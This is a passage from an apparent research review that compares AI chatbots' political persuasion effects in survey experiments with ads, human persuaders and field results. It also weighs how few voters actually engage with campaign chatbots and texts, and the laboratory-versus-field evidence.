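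Effects were much larger in two other countries. The gap between the opposing chatbots was 10.0 points before Canada's 2025 election (1,530 participants) and 9.9 points before Poland's (2,118 participants), on the same kind of scale. By the same reasoning, each chatbot moved the average participant by about 5 points.

In both countries, the researchers told some of the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, and the gap fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. Telling the Polish chatbots not to tailor their arguments to the person made no detectable difference. The smaller gap doesn't establish that facts account for most of the persuasion, because the instructions also prohibited rationality and critical thinking. A reviewer of the article, whose working title was *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, noted this in a report the journal published with it. The chatbots given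 these instructions may have been less persuasive because they were worse at conversation.

The largest effects came from a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, which Lin and colleagues tested on 501 residents. Here the design depended on where people started:

- Strong opponents talked either to a chatbot that argued for the measure or to a control chatbot. The persuasive chatbot raised support by 14.8 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 23.7. This group had only 99 people.
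- Strong supporters talked either to a chatbot that argued against the measure or to a control chatbot. Their support fell by 5.6 points.
- Everyone in between talked to a chatbot on one side or the other, and the two groups ended up 22.7 points apart.

The conversations had no detectable effect on opinions about cannabis. If participants had merely become more agreeable, or more relaxed about drugs in general, their views on cannabis would probably have shifted too. The contrast between the ballot measure and the presidential race also matches the field evidence, in which campaigns had clear effects on ballot measures and almost none in general elections.

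### Chatbots and policy issues

Most chatbot experiments concern policies rather than candidates. In the largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed one of 707 political statements with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The paper first reported 76,977 participants, but a February 2026 correction changed this to 76,977 responses from 42,357 people.

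Participants could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The best-known commercial models moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points. These are averages over everyone in the treatment group, including people who already agreed, whereas the 3.9-point figure is for Trump supporters only.

The study tested what makes a chatbot more persuasive. Larger models did slightly better, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training adding about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by about 3 points.

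Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to train models specifically for persuasion. Teaching them to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no detectable effect. In a second method, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a separate model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for openly available models, but only 0.6 to a baseline of 9.8 for commercial models. The gain from post-training given in the paper's abstract, "as much as 51%", is a maximum, and a typical gain is considerably smaller.

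The wording of the instructions mattered about as much. Of eight strategies, telling the model to provide facts and evidence was the most effective. It added 2.3 points compared with just telling the model to be persuasive, a gain of 27%. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that combining all these methods has an estimated effect of 16 points on average and 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

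Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most persuasive models made the most claims, and more of those claims were wrong. A campaign that worried about being caught making false claims might therefore accept a smaller effect than the 16 points.

It is less clear how much the conversation itself contributes. In the same study, reading a 200-word message written by a chatbot moved people by 6 or 7 points, and talking to the chatbot added about 3 more. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear benefit from conversation. In its two experiments, on immigration and on teachers' political views in the classroom, some participants read a single message from GPT-4, either generic or tailored to them. Others had a six-turn conversation in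 which the model either argued directly or asked questions meant to draw out their own reasons for changing their minds. The researchers had predicted that the conversations would work best, but all four approaches were about equally persuasive.

The two results may be compatible. All four approaches had effects of only about 2.5 to 4 points, and the experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points or more. If conversation makes a message 50% more persuasive, as it did in the British study, it would have added between 1 and 2 points here, which the experiments could easily have missed.

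### Chatbots against ads and human persuaders

The fairest way to compare a chatbot with an ad is to test both in the same survey. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, did this in two experiments with participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first, 5,198 people either talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute persuasive video or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the persuasive video both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. In the persuasive video, a teacher described talented students who couldn't afford to attend.

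Both treatments raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points. It made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a human.

Three minutes is long for a political ad, and the researchers had picked the video because it had worked well before. Their second experiment, with 5,267 people, therefore used real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It covered tuition, access to restrooms for transgender people and the minimum wage. The ads were indistinguishable from the chatbot in the share of people they persuaded to support the position, and slightly more persuasive on the full five-point scale.

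*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (December 2025) also found no statistically significant difference overall between language models and human persuaders. The models' average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations.

The meta-analysis includes only seven studies with 12 estimates, and nearly half of its 17,422 participants come from the experiments by Chen and colleagues, so it is only partly independent of those experiments. Results varied widely between studies. The search ended in May 2025, and several of the studies used GPT-3, a model from 2020, so the average is weak evidence about current chatbots.

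Newer models did better in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people. On immigration, the chatbots raised the share of people who supported the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. Effects for the four models in that comparison ranged from 18.8 points for xAI's Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

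This is the study's only direct comparison with an ad. The researchers had planned another on the minimum wage, but a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the ad. They substituted the result from their 2025 experiment, adjusted for differences between the two samples, which gave effects of 5.9 points for the ad and 13.6 for the chatbots. Without the adjustment, the ad's effect was 9.7 points. The chatbots' effect was more than double the ad's with the adjustment and about 40% larger without it. A second experiment, with newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not include an ad.

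Better models may explain the change since 2025, but the conversations were also longer. The chatbot typically wrote fewer than 300 words in the 2025 experiments, but it wrote 614 in the later study's comparison with the video. The instructions also differed, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the models.

Chen and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the idea that persuasion depends mainly on facts. They reused the instruction that had worked best in the British study, and on average it did no better than a plain request to persuade. It seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but it cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 points to 11.

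The most demanding tests of chatbots against people are in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 with several kinds of human persuader in text conversations. The first experiment covered ten British policy questions, and the control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and most also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they compared with the AI.

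Ordinary online workers moved people by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale. Workers who had come through a four-round persuasion tournament moved them by 7.2 points, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI models moved people by about 13 points, although the debaters had chosen the policy positions and been paid to research them.

Speed seems to explain most of the advantage. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length in a follow-up experiment, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours practising against it and studying their old conversations. The AI's advantage may therefore be smaller in speech, because people can't listen to 300 words as quickly as they can read them.

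### The subject matters more than the persuader

Ordinary workers with no training changed opinions by nearly 5 points in a text chat, so humans as well as AI can produce large effects in surveys. In the field experiments, professional canvassers who talked to people face to face about candidates close to an election had almost no effect. Large effects in surveys depend heavily on what people are asked to change their minds about, as the table shows.

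| Subject | Message | Immediate effect | Compared with | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential vote, 2016 | Campaign ads | 0.7 percentage points | Unrelated ad | Coppock, Hill and Vavreck |
| Harris or Trump, 2024 | Chatbot | 2.9 scale points | Opposing chatbot | Lin and colleagues |
| Canadian party leaders, 2025 | Chatbot | 10.0 scale points | Opposing chatbot | Lin and colleagues |
| Psychedelics measure, strong opponents | Chatbot | 14.8 scale points | Control chatbot | Lin and colleagues |
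| British policies | Untrained human, by text | 4.7 scale points | Unrelated chat | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| British policies | Chatbot | About 13 scale points | Unrelated chat | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Tuition for illegal immigrants | Short video | 13.5 percentage points | Unrelated video | Chen and colleagues |
| Tuition for illegal immigrants | Chatbot | 20.3 percentage points | Unrelated video | Chen and colleagues |

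A short video changed support for a tuition policy about twenty times as much as presidential ads changed votes. Replacing the video with a chatbot increased the effect by only half. The factor of twenty is rough, because the samples and questions differ and the tuition figures count people who moved from neutral to mild support as persuaded. But in surveys that tested both a chatbot and an ad, the difference between them was never nearly that large.

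### From opinions to actions

Nearly all these studies measure what people say they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed a petition. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address, and only people who finished the process were counted.

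The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations on a neutral topic. They also increased donations to the organizations behind the petitions. These are changes in real behaviour, so they are harder to dismiss than a change on a rating scale, although signing a petition takes little effort.

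The chatbots mostly got people to act on views they already held. They increased signing mainly among people who had supported the cause from the start, and changed opinions mainly among those who hadn't. Telling the chatbots to provide information about the issue was among the best instructions for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

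Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a version of the chatbot changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. They warn that studies that measure only opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour. The warning is reasonable, but the correlations are based on only 15 versions of the chatbot in one experiment and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderately strong relationship.

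### What "four times a political ad" compares

News coverage of the US election experiment often repeats that the chatbot was about four times as persuasive as a political ad. Bailey and Torres explain this figure by comparing the 3.9-point shift among Trump supporters with the average effect of ads that researchers had tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The ratio implies that a typical ad moved people by about 1 point out of 100. The 59 experiments in 2016 found a similar effect of 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 1.25% of the range.

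The ads and the chatbot were therefore tested in different years, in separate surveys with different participants and questions. Chen and colleagues criticize such indirect comparisons for this reason. A six-minute conversation also allows far more time for persuasion than a 30-second ad.

The ratio also depends on which chatbot result is used. The 3.9-point effect comes from the more responsive of the two groups of opponents. Averaged over all participants, each chatbot had an effect of about 1.4 points, hardly more than an ad's. On vote choice, half the gap between the opposing chatbots is 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, about twice the 0.7 points for ads. The larger ratio may still be right for Trump supporters, because ads had similarly small effects on people of every party. For the electorate as a whole, a ratio of one or two fits the evidence better and agrees with the direct comparisons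 on policy issues.

Lin and colleagues seem to have held a similar view. In a passage they drafted in response to reviewers of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, they called their effects "not that much larger" than those of traditional ads, particularly in the US presidential race.

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from the same two studies. Vargiu and Nai write that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale" from advertising, which they say shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. That figure comes from Kalla and Broockman's meta-analysis of field experiments, so they are comparing votes in real campaigns with survey ratings. Lisa Argyle, the political scientist who led the GPT-4 experiments on immigration and teachers, was less impressed, calling the models "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive" in *Political persuasion by artificial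 intelligence* (2025).

None of these ratios carries over to field results, because they describe only people who were already watching or chatting. They don't measure how many voters would do either without being paid.

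## Comparisons of the same message in both settings

When a canvass in Ohio persuades nobody and a chatbot in an online survey persuades many people, the difference may come from the setting or from the different messages, voters and questions in the two experiments. A few researchers have removed some of these differences by delivering the same message in both settings, or by recruiting both groups from the same population. These studies are rare and mostly small, but they provide the most direct evidence on how much of an effect disappears in the field.

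### Newspaper stories in Tallahassee

*Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects* (Jerit, Barabas and Clifford, 2013) compares a laboratory experiment and a field experiment that used the same newspaper stories in the same city at about the same time. The researchers drew 12,000 registered voters in Leon County, Florida, who lived within five miles of the centre of Tallahassee and did not subscribe to the local paper, and randomly assigned half to each experiment.

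The 6,000 people in the laboratory arm got a letter offering $30 to come to a university campus for a study of political attitudes. A computer randomly assigned those who came either to read four stories from the Tallahassee Democrat before answering questions or to go straight to the questions. In the field arm, half the households received the Sunday paper free for a month, with a flyer telling them they had won it in a draw. After two Sunday papers, which carried the same four stories, the researchers mailed everyone in the field arm the questionnaire that the laboratory participants were answering that week.

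The stories were about plans by Florida's new governor, Rick Scott, to cut public jobs and make state employees pay towards their pensions, and much of the coverage was critical. In the laboratory, 23% of the people who read them approved of Scott's performance, compared with 32% of the control group. Support for cutting property and business taxes was 25% among readers and 38% in the control group. In the field, the paper made almost no difference to Scott's approval, which was 27% among people who were sent it and 26% among those who weren't. Support for the tax cuts was 3 points lower among people who were sent the paper, well within the margin of error.

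Six of the 17 outcomes moved significantly in the laboratory but not in the field, although two of the six were marginal. One outcome moved significantly only in the field, where the paper reduced support for spending cuts over tax rises by 6 points. With 17 outcomes, chance alone would produce about one false positive.

Ignoring direction, the laboratory effects were about 3 percentage points larger on average, but this figure probably exaggerates the difference. Noisier estimates tend to fall further from zero even when a message has no effect, and the laboratory estimates were noisier because only 417 people came to the campus, while 1,135 returned the questionnaire. Based on the published standard errors, the laboratory average would have been about 1.4 points higher even if the stories had changed nobody's mind in either setting.

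A second analysis is more convincing. Jerit and her colleagues counted how many of the four stories were relevant to each question. The gap between laboratory and field grew by nearly 2 points with each relevant story, and there was no gap on questions unrelated to the stories, such as approval of Barack Obama. Noise can't explain this pattern, because it would affect the unrelated questions just as much. On the five questions to which all four stories were relevant, the average effect was about 8 points in the laboratory and less than half a point in the same direction in the field.

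However, the pattern could reflect either a real effect or a demand effect, and the experiment can't separate the two. A story about the governor should change opinions of the governor more than opinions of the president, so a real effect would be largest on the questions closest to the story. A demand effect would also be largest on those questions, because their purpose was easiest to guess.

The field results are also effects per person targeted. Jerit and colleagues could adjust for the few households that cancelled the free subscription, which made little difference, but not for people who never opened the paper. If a quarter of the people who were sent it read the political stories, and reading had the same 8-point effect as on campus, the field experiment would show an effect of 2 points, which is smaller than the standard error on most of the questions. So the results show that sending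 people a newspaper does much less than sitting them down to read it, but not that people who read the stories at home reacted less than people who read them on campus.

People who were sent the paper paid some attention to it. They were more likely than the control group to say they were following stories about the state legislature's coming session.

The delay between receiving the stories and answering the questionnaire may account for part of the gap. About 40% of the field respondents returned their questionnaires during the week of the laboratory sessions, so their delay was closer to that in the laboratory. Of the four outcomes that had differed significantly between the two settings, three no longer did among these early respondents. Across all 17 outcomes, the correlation between laboratory and field effects rose from 0.21 to 0.43. But the early group had only 448 people, and differences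 are harder to detect in a smaller sample. People also chose when to reply, and those who replied early may have been keener readers.

The people who took part in the two settings may also have differed. Random assignment made the two halves of the original 12,000 comparable, but only 7% of the laboratory half came to the campus and only 19% of the field half returned the questionnaire. Relatively few Democrats and older people came to the laboratory. Adjusting for the recorded differences did not change the results, but these did not include how willing people were to travel to the campus to answer questions about politics.

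### Government announcements in the news

In their earlier study, Barabas and Jerit compared survey experiments with real announcements. In April 2007, the trustees of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, reported on its finances. A few weeks earlier, two polling firms had shown randomly chosen respondents a paragraph saying that Medicare's trust fund would run out in 2018 and the fund for Social Security, the public pension system, in 2040. After the announcement, the firms put the same survey questions to people who had not read the paragraph. Barabas and Jerit repeated the exercise in 2008, when the government introduced a new citizenship test for immigrants.

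The table compares the effect of reading about the subject in the survey with the effect of the real news on people who were likely to have seen it. All figures are in percentage points, and positive numbers mean a change in the direction the message implied.

| Subject | Knew the fact: survey | Knew the fact: real news | Changed belief: survey | Changed belief: real news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, first firm | 15 | 13 | 11 | 8 |
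| Medicare, second firm | 22 | 9 | 4 | −6 |
| Citizenship test | 15 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 17 | 11 | 7 | 1 |

People learned about two thirds as much from the news as from the survey, but the news had almost none of the survey's effect on their beliefs. People who saw the news could say which fund would run out first, but were hardly more worried about Medicare. Barabas and Jerit suggest that changing a belief takes more thought than remembering a fact, and that people think harder about a paragraph in a survey than about an item in the news.

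Among the public as a whole, the announcements had no detectable effect even on knowledge. In the first firm's survey, the share who knew that Medicare would run out first was 47% before the announcement and 45% afterwards. However, only about 30% of the respondents mainly used a news source that had carried the information, so a 13-point effect in that group would have raised the overall figure by about 4 points, which a survey of 163 people could easily have missed.

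The comparison has other weaknesses. Nobody randomized who saw the news. Barabas and Jerit inferred exposure from each person's main news source, and for the second Medicare survey, which hadn't asked about sources, they used a college degree as a substitute. Their samples were also small. If the real news had changed beliefs as much as the survey experiments did, the three comparisons would have had a 54%, 38% and 40% chance of detecting the effect. Barabas and Jerit calculate that all three would have missed such an effect only 17% of the time, which makes equally large effects unlikely. They could have missed effects half as large much more easily.

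In the citizenship study, the message differed too. The survey showed people a colour photograph of new citizens taking the oath of allegiance, and afterwards they were less likely to say that immigrants take jobs from people already in the country. Barabas and Jerit attribute this to the positive image of legal immigrants. Someone who heard about the new test on the radio would have learned the same fact without seeing the picture, so a smaller change in their beliefs may have nothing to do with being outside a survey.

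### A negative campaign mailer

Unlike the previous two comparisons, *Campaign Mailers and Intent to Turnout* (Doherty and Adler, 2019) used campaign material. It compared a survey experiment on a negative mailer with similar field experiments. The outcome was whether people intended to vote, not whom they would vote for.

The field experiments, from the 2012 elections, show that a message's effect can depend on when it arrives, which complicates all such comparisons. Doherty and Adler report in *Campaign mailers can affect voter attitudes* that both positive and negative mailers increased turnout and recognition of the candidates when they arrived months before the election. Mailers that arrived close to the election had little effect, probably because interested voters had already informed themselves.

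A survey experiment therefore has no single field result to match. If a survey accurately predicted a mailer's effect in the summer, it would overstate the same mailer's effect in the last weeks of the campaign. A researcher who compared the survey with only one of these results could reasonably conclude that surveys predict field results well or badly, depending on which one they chose.

### The order of effects and their size

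A laboratory result can hold up in the field in two senses. The messages that work best in the laboratory may also work best in the field, or a message may have an equally large effect in both. The first can be true without the second, as in this invented example.

| Message | Effect in the laboratory (points) | Effect in the field (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2 |
| B | 4 | 0.4 |
| C | 6 | 0.6 |
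| D | 10 | 1.0 |

Every effect is 90% smaller in the field, but the messages rank in the same order. A rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists on a scale from −1 to 1, would therefore be 1. It would also be 1 if the field effects were half or a hundredth the size of the laboratory effects. A campaign that used the laboratory results to choose a message would correctly pick D, but if it also used them to predict how many votes D would win, its estimate would be ten times too high.

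Researchers would have trouble confirming the order in the field, where messages A and D differ by only 0.8 points. Detecting a one-point difference requires about 39,000 people in each group, so by the same calculation, detecting a 0.8-point difference would require about 60,000 in each.

Most reviews of the evidence report correlations, which mainly show whether effects rank in the same order in both settings. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, began with about 80 papers that mentioned a comparison between the two settings and kept 12 pairs of experiments in which the researchers had explicitly set out to compare them. Across the 21 effects these pairs measured, the rank correlation was 0.73.

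The correlation is strong, but only two of the 12 pairs concerned political messages: the Tallahassee study and a test of political ads with racial content. The rest included experiments on whether competition makes people pick more oranges, whether diners order more when they split the bill, and whether higher wages discourage bribery. If some kinds of treatment, such as paying people, have large effects in both settings and others have small effects in both, the correlation across such varied experiments will be high. It therefore doesn't show that the most persuasive of ten campaign ads in a laboratory will also be the most persuasive on television.

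The political evidence in the collection is less encouraging. Coppock and Green sensibly included only one of the Tallahassee study's 17 outcomes to avoid giving that study too much weight. When they included all 17, the correlation fell to 0.56. Within the Tallahassee study alone, the correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.21, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

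Nine of the 12 field experiments also measured their outcomes immediately, as laboratory experiments usually do. Campaign experiments often measure outcomes days or weeks later, so the collection mostly lacks one of the main differences between campaigns and laboratories.

Selective reporting could also distort the figure. Coppock and Green illustrate this with eight hypothetical pairs of experiments whose results have a correlation of 0.14. If researchers don't report two of the pairs, the correlation among the other six is 0.76. Nobody knows how many real comparisons researchers have left unpublished, or whether those showed more or less agreement.

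Sampling error works in the other direction, because noisy estimates make a correlation look weaker than it is. Coppock and Green therefore also estimated the correlation between the true effects. They divided the ordinary correlation by a factor based on the reliability of each set of estimates, meaning how closely a repeat of the same experiments would agree with the first results. Their answer was 0.80. A later correction, *Errata On Coppock and Green (2015)*, lowers it to 0.73, mainly because the original calculation had squared the reliabilities:

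0.65 ÷ √(0.88 × 0.90) = 0.73

The rank correlation has the same value by coincidence, and the correction does not affect it.

A much larger review, *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012), collected 217 comparisons between laboratory and field results from 82 meta-analyses across psychology and found an overall correlation of 0.71. The correlation was 0.89 in workplace psychology, and excluding those comparisons lowered the overall figure to 0.55. In social psychology, the branch closest to persuasion research, the correlation was 0.53.

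In 30 of 215 comparisons, the effect ran in opposite directions in the laboratory and the field. Social psychology accounted for 21 of these reversals. About 23% of small effects changed direction, compared with 3% of large ones. Jarrett (2012), in *Do psychology findings replicate outside the lab?*, quotes Mitchell's conclusion that "many small effects from the laboratory will turn out to be unreliable". This is a problem for research on campaigns, where almost every effect is small.

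In Mitchell's data, laboratory and field effects were almost exactly the same size on average. The average effect in both settings was a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 17 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly, and the average difference between the settings was 0.01. Individual comparisons varied widely, with some effects much larger in the laboratory and others much larger in the field.

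Laboratories therefore don't inflate psychological effects in general. If controlled studies of political persuasion consistently find larger effects than field experiments do, the reason is probably how researchers study persuasion or what campaigns are like. But these averages cover topics as different as leadership and aggression, so researchers can't use them to estimate how much smaller the effect of a chatbot or an ad would be in the field.

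### Deep canvassing at the door and by AI

Conversations about prejudice are a different case because the strongest evidence of persuasion comes from the field. In deep canvassing, a canvasser asks voters about their own experiences, listens without judging and tells a story in return. The aim is usually to reduce hostility towards a group, or opposition to policies that would help it.

Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably Reducing Transphobia*, tested the method in South Florida with 501 voters and 56 canvassers. Canvassers talked with voters on their doorsteps for about ten minutes and encouraged them to see things from a transgender person's point of view. A placebo group talked about recycling instead. The researchers measured both groups' attitudes in surveys that seemed unrelated to the visit.

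The conversations substantially reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The effect was larger than the average fall in Americans' prejudice against gay people between 1998 and 2012. Voters also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, and remained so after they saw opposing arguments. Both transgender and non-transgender canvassers were effective.

*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) followed this with three larger experiments on attitudes to transgender people and to immigrants without legal status. 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters in seven places. The effects were modest, at 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations, or about 4, 4 and 2 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly. They are still clearer than any effect the same researchers found for candidates in general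 elections.

The first of the three experiments is the most useful for explaining the gap, because it varied what canvassers said while keeping the setting the same. Some canvassers only presented arguments about immigration, while others presented the same arguments and also exchanged personal stories with voters. Arguments alone had no effect on attitudes, but adding the stories reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months.

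The arguments can't have failed because the survey was unable to detect persuasion, since the same survey detected the effect of the stories. Some voters also did change their minds about immigration on their doorsteps. Although the arguments had no effect there, chatbots that argued for lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants raised support by 13 to 20 percentage points in the online experiments by Chen and colleagues. The policies and arguments differed, and Chen and colleagues measured support straight after the conversation, so some of their effect may have faded before a later survey.

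Researchers have since tried automating deep canvassing. Costello and colleagues found that conversations with an AI reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations, and they could still detect the effect five weeks later. On a question that splits people evenly, an effect of this size would be about 6 percentage points, compared with 2 to 4 points in Kalla and Broockman's three experiments.

The studies used different measures of prejudice and different groups of people, and an effect that is detectable after five weeks may have shrunk by then, so the results don't show that the AI was 50% more persuasive than a good canvasser. The canvassers also had a harder job, because they had to start a conversation with whoever opened the door, including people who would never have chosen to discuss the subject, whereas an AI can only persuade someone who is willing to keep typing. The two sets of results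 are similar in size. Both are far below the double-digit effects of chatbots on policy questions, and they are closer to each other than the effects of arguments in surveys are to the effects of arguments at the door.

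## Exposure and attention

A leaflet can change someone's vote only if it arrives and they notice it, read enough of it to follow the argument, and understand what they read. Campaigns lose people at every step. Nearly half of the plays of Acronym's videos in 2020 stopped within two seconds. Nobody knows how many people in Tallahassee opened their free newspaper.

Controlled studies remove the first two steps. Participants have to get past the message to finish the survey and get paid, so they always receive it and can hardly fail to notice it. This forced exposure also makes the third step much easier. In their 2025 experiments, Chen and colleagues told participants to pay careful attention to the videos, and in the second experiment participants had to stay on the video or chatbot page for at least 30 seconds. Almost everyone stayed to the end, and in the chatbot groups final answers are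 missing for only 1% to 3% of people.

Forced exposure can't make anyone think about a message, and some participants skim. Still, a message in a survey gets far more attention than a leaflet on a doormat. To find the effect per person reached, researchers divide by the share of people reached. A forecast for the field does the reverse:

effect per person targeted = share of people reached × effect per person reached

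The number of people reached and the average effect per person reached must use the same definition of "reached." A text message reaches almost every phone it is sent to, but if all those phones count as reached, the average effect must include people who deleted the text unread.

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that exposure usually decides the result because it varies far more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The chatbot studies fit this pattern. In the British experiments, the best AI models were about three times as persuasive as untrained people. The difference in exposure between a survey in which everyone talks to the chatbot and a campaign in which hardly anyone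 does is many times larger.

### How many people talk to a campaign's chatbot

In early 2025, Chen and colleagues ran ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with an AI about a political issue. The first ad offered no payment. It reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, but only 55 people, fewer than one in ten of those who clicked, typed anything to the chatbot.

The second ad offered a $1 gift card, and 8,253 people saw it. Of these, 248 took the survey, 102 made at least one statement to the chatbot, and 73 made two or more. Payment seems to have roughly tripled the share who said something, although the two ads also ran at different times. Many of the extra people apparently came only for the dollar. In 59% of the paid conversations, the user wrote nothing and saw only the chatbot's greeting, which asked for an opinion and made no argument.

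Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections mostly used text messages instead. According to a Republican strategist in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a person nearly always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* gives figures for Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia, and for Vector Political, a Democratic firm that runs AI text conversations for many campaigns.

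| Outreach | Contacts | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid Meta ad | 14,523 accounts | 55 (at least one statement) | 0.4% |
| Meta ad offering $1 | 8,253 people | 73 (at least two statements) | 0.9% |
| Vector Political's texts | Over 3 million texts | Over 35,000 | About 1.2% |
| Parsi campaign's texts | 23,000 texts | About 400 | 1.7% |

The figures for texts come from the campaign and the firm, and they count texts rather than people. If some voters got several texts, the share of people who had a conversation was higher than the reported rate. Even so, all four attempts, using two methods, had rates below 2%.

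Vector's partner Marty Santalucia told KERA News that 5% to 10% of people respond to the firm's texts, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more. Between 0.5% and 2% of recipients would therefore have a long exchange, which is consistent with the table. He told CBS News that 10% to 20% of repliers stay in the conversation for at least an hour. Because people put the phone down between messages, an hour-long text conversation involves much less than an hour of attention.

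If each of Parsi's conversations moved vote choice by 5 percentage points, a very good result for a general election, the effect per person texted would be 1.7% of that, or about 0.09 points. The campaign would gain 20 votes from 23,000 texts.

A better chatbot would not help much. If it doubled the effect of each conversation, the campaign would gain 40 votes, and if it won over everyone who talked to it, the gain would be only 1.7 points. At 5 points per conversation, one recipient in five would have to talk to the chatbot to produce a gain of one point per person texted. Canvassers in Wisconsin in 2008 reached about that share of the people on their list.

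A much weaker message can have the same average effect if more people see it. If half of the people targeted by an ad watched it, the ad would match the chatbot's 0.09 points by moving each viewer less than 0.2 points, an effect too small for almost any experiment to detect.

The calculation leaves out any benefit to campaigns from the conversations beyond immediate persuasion. The software can score each voter's support for the candidate from 0 to 100, which helps campaigns decide whom to contact again, and Parsi phoned many of the people it had marked as opponents. If those calls changed minds, the chatbot contributed to that. Even a tiny response rate can also produce many conversations. Chen and colleagues calculate that if 130 million American adults saw their paid ad, about 1.1 million would have a conversation of at least two statements, assuming the response rate held at that scale.

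### How people judge outreach by AI

Fewer people might reply once they know a machine is writing to them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) studied this with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read a description of a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to discuss it. The researchers randomly varied whether the conversation would be with a person or an AI chatbot, and whether it was meant to inform or to persuade.

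People judged the chatbot more harshly on five of six outcomes in both countries. On seven-point scales, they rated AI outreach about 0.6 points less acceptable than human outreach, and rated the organization behind it about half a point lower. They also saw AI outreach as less beneficial and a greater threat to their freedom to decide for themselves, and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future.

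The exception was willingness to take part, the outcome that matters most for exposure. It differed between humans and AI by only 0.02 points in the United States and 0.03 in Britain. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people were already so reluctant to talk to an opposing campaign that their interest could hardly fall further. But average willingness was 3.6 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain on a scale that starts at 1, and in Britain it did fall, by 0.23 points, when the stated purpose was to persuade. A simpler explanation is that people dislike the use of AI but don't base their decision to take part on it.

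Stated willingness also predicts behaviour poorly. An average near the middle of the scale suggests that many people would talk to a campaign, but only one or two in a hundred do. The participants were paid survey-takers judging a written description, not people receiving an unexpected text from a politician. If the dislike is real, it may reduce replies later, as people who have received a few AI texts start to ignore or block them.

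Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group aligned with the Democrats, told CBS News that some people who won't speak to an organizer on their doorstep are happy to speak to a chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found some support for this in Britain, where people who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively well to the idea of talking to an AI. The American results were in the same direction but weren't statistically significant.

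### People who would rather not listen

The example of 20 votes assumed, without any particular reason, that people who reply to a text would respond to the conversation like participants in a study. Some may reply to a candidate's text because they already support the candidate, and others because they want an argument. People with no interest in politics, who might be the easiest to persuade, may delete the text.

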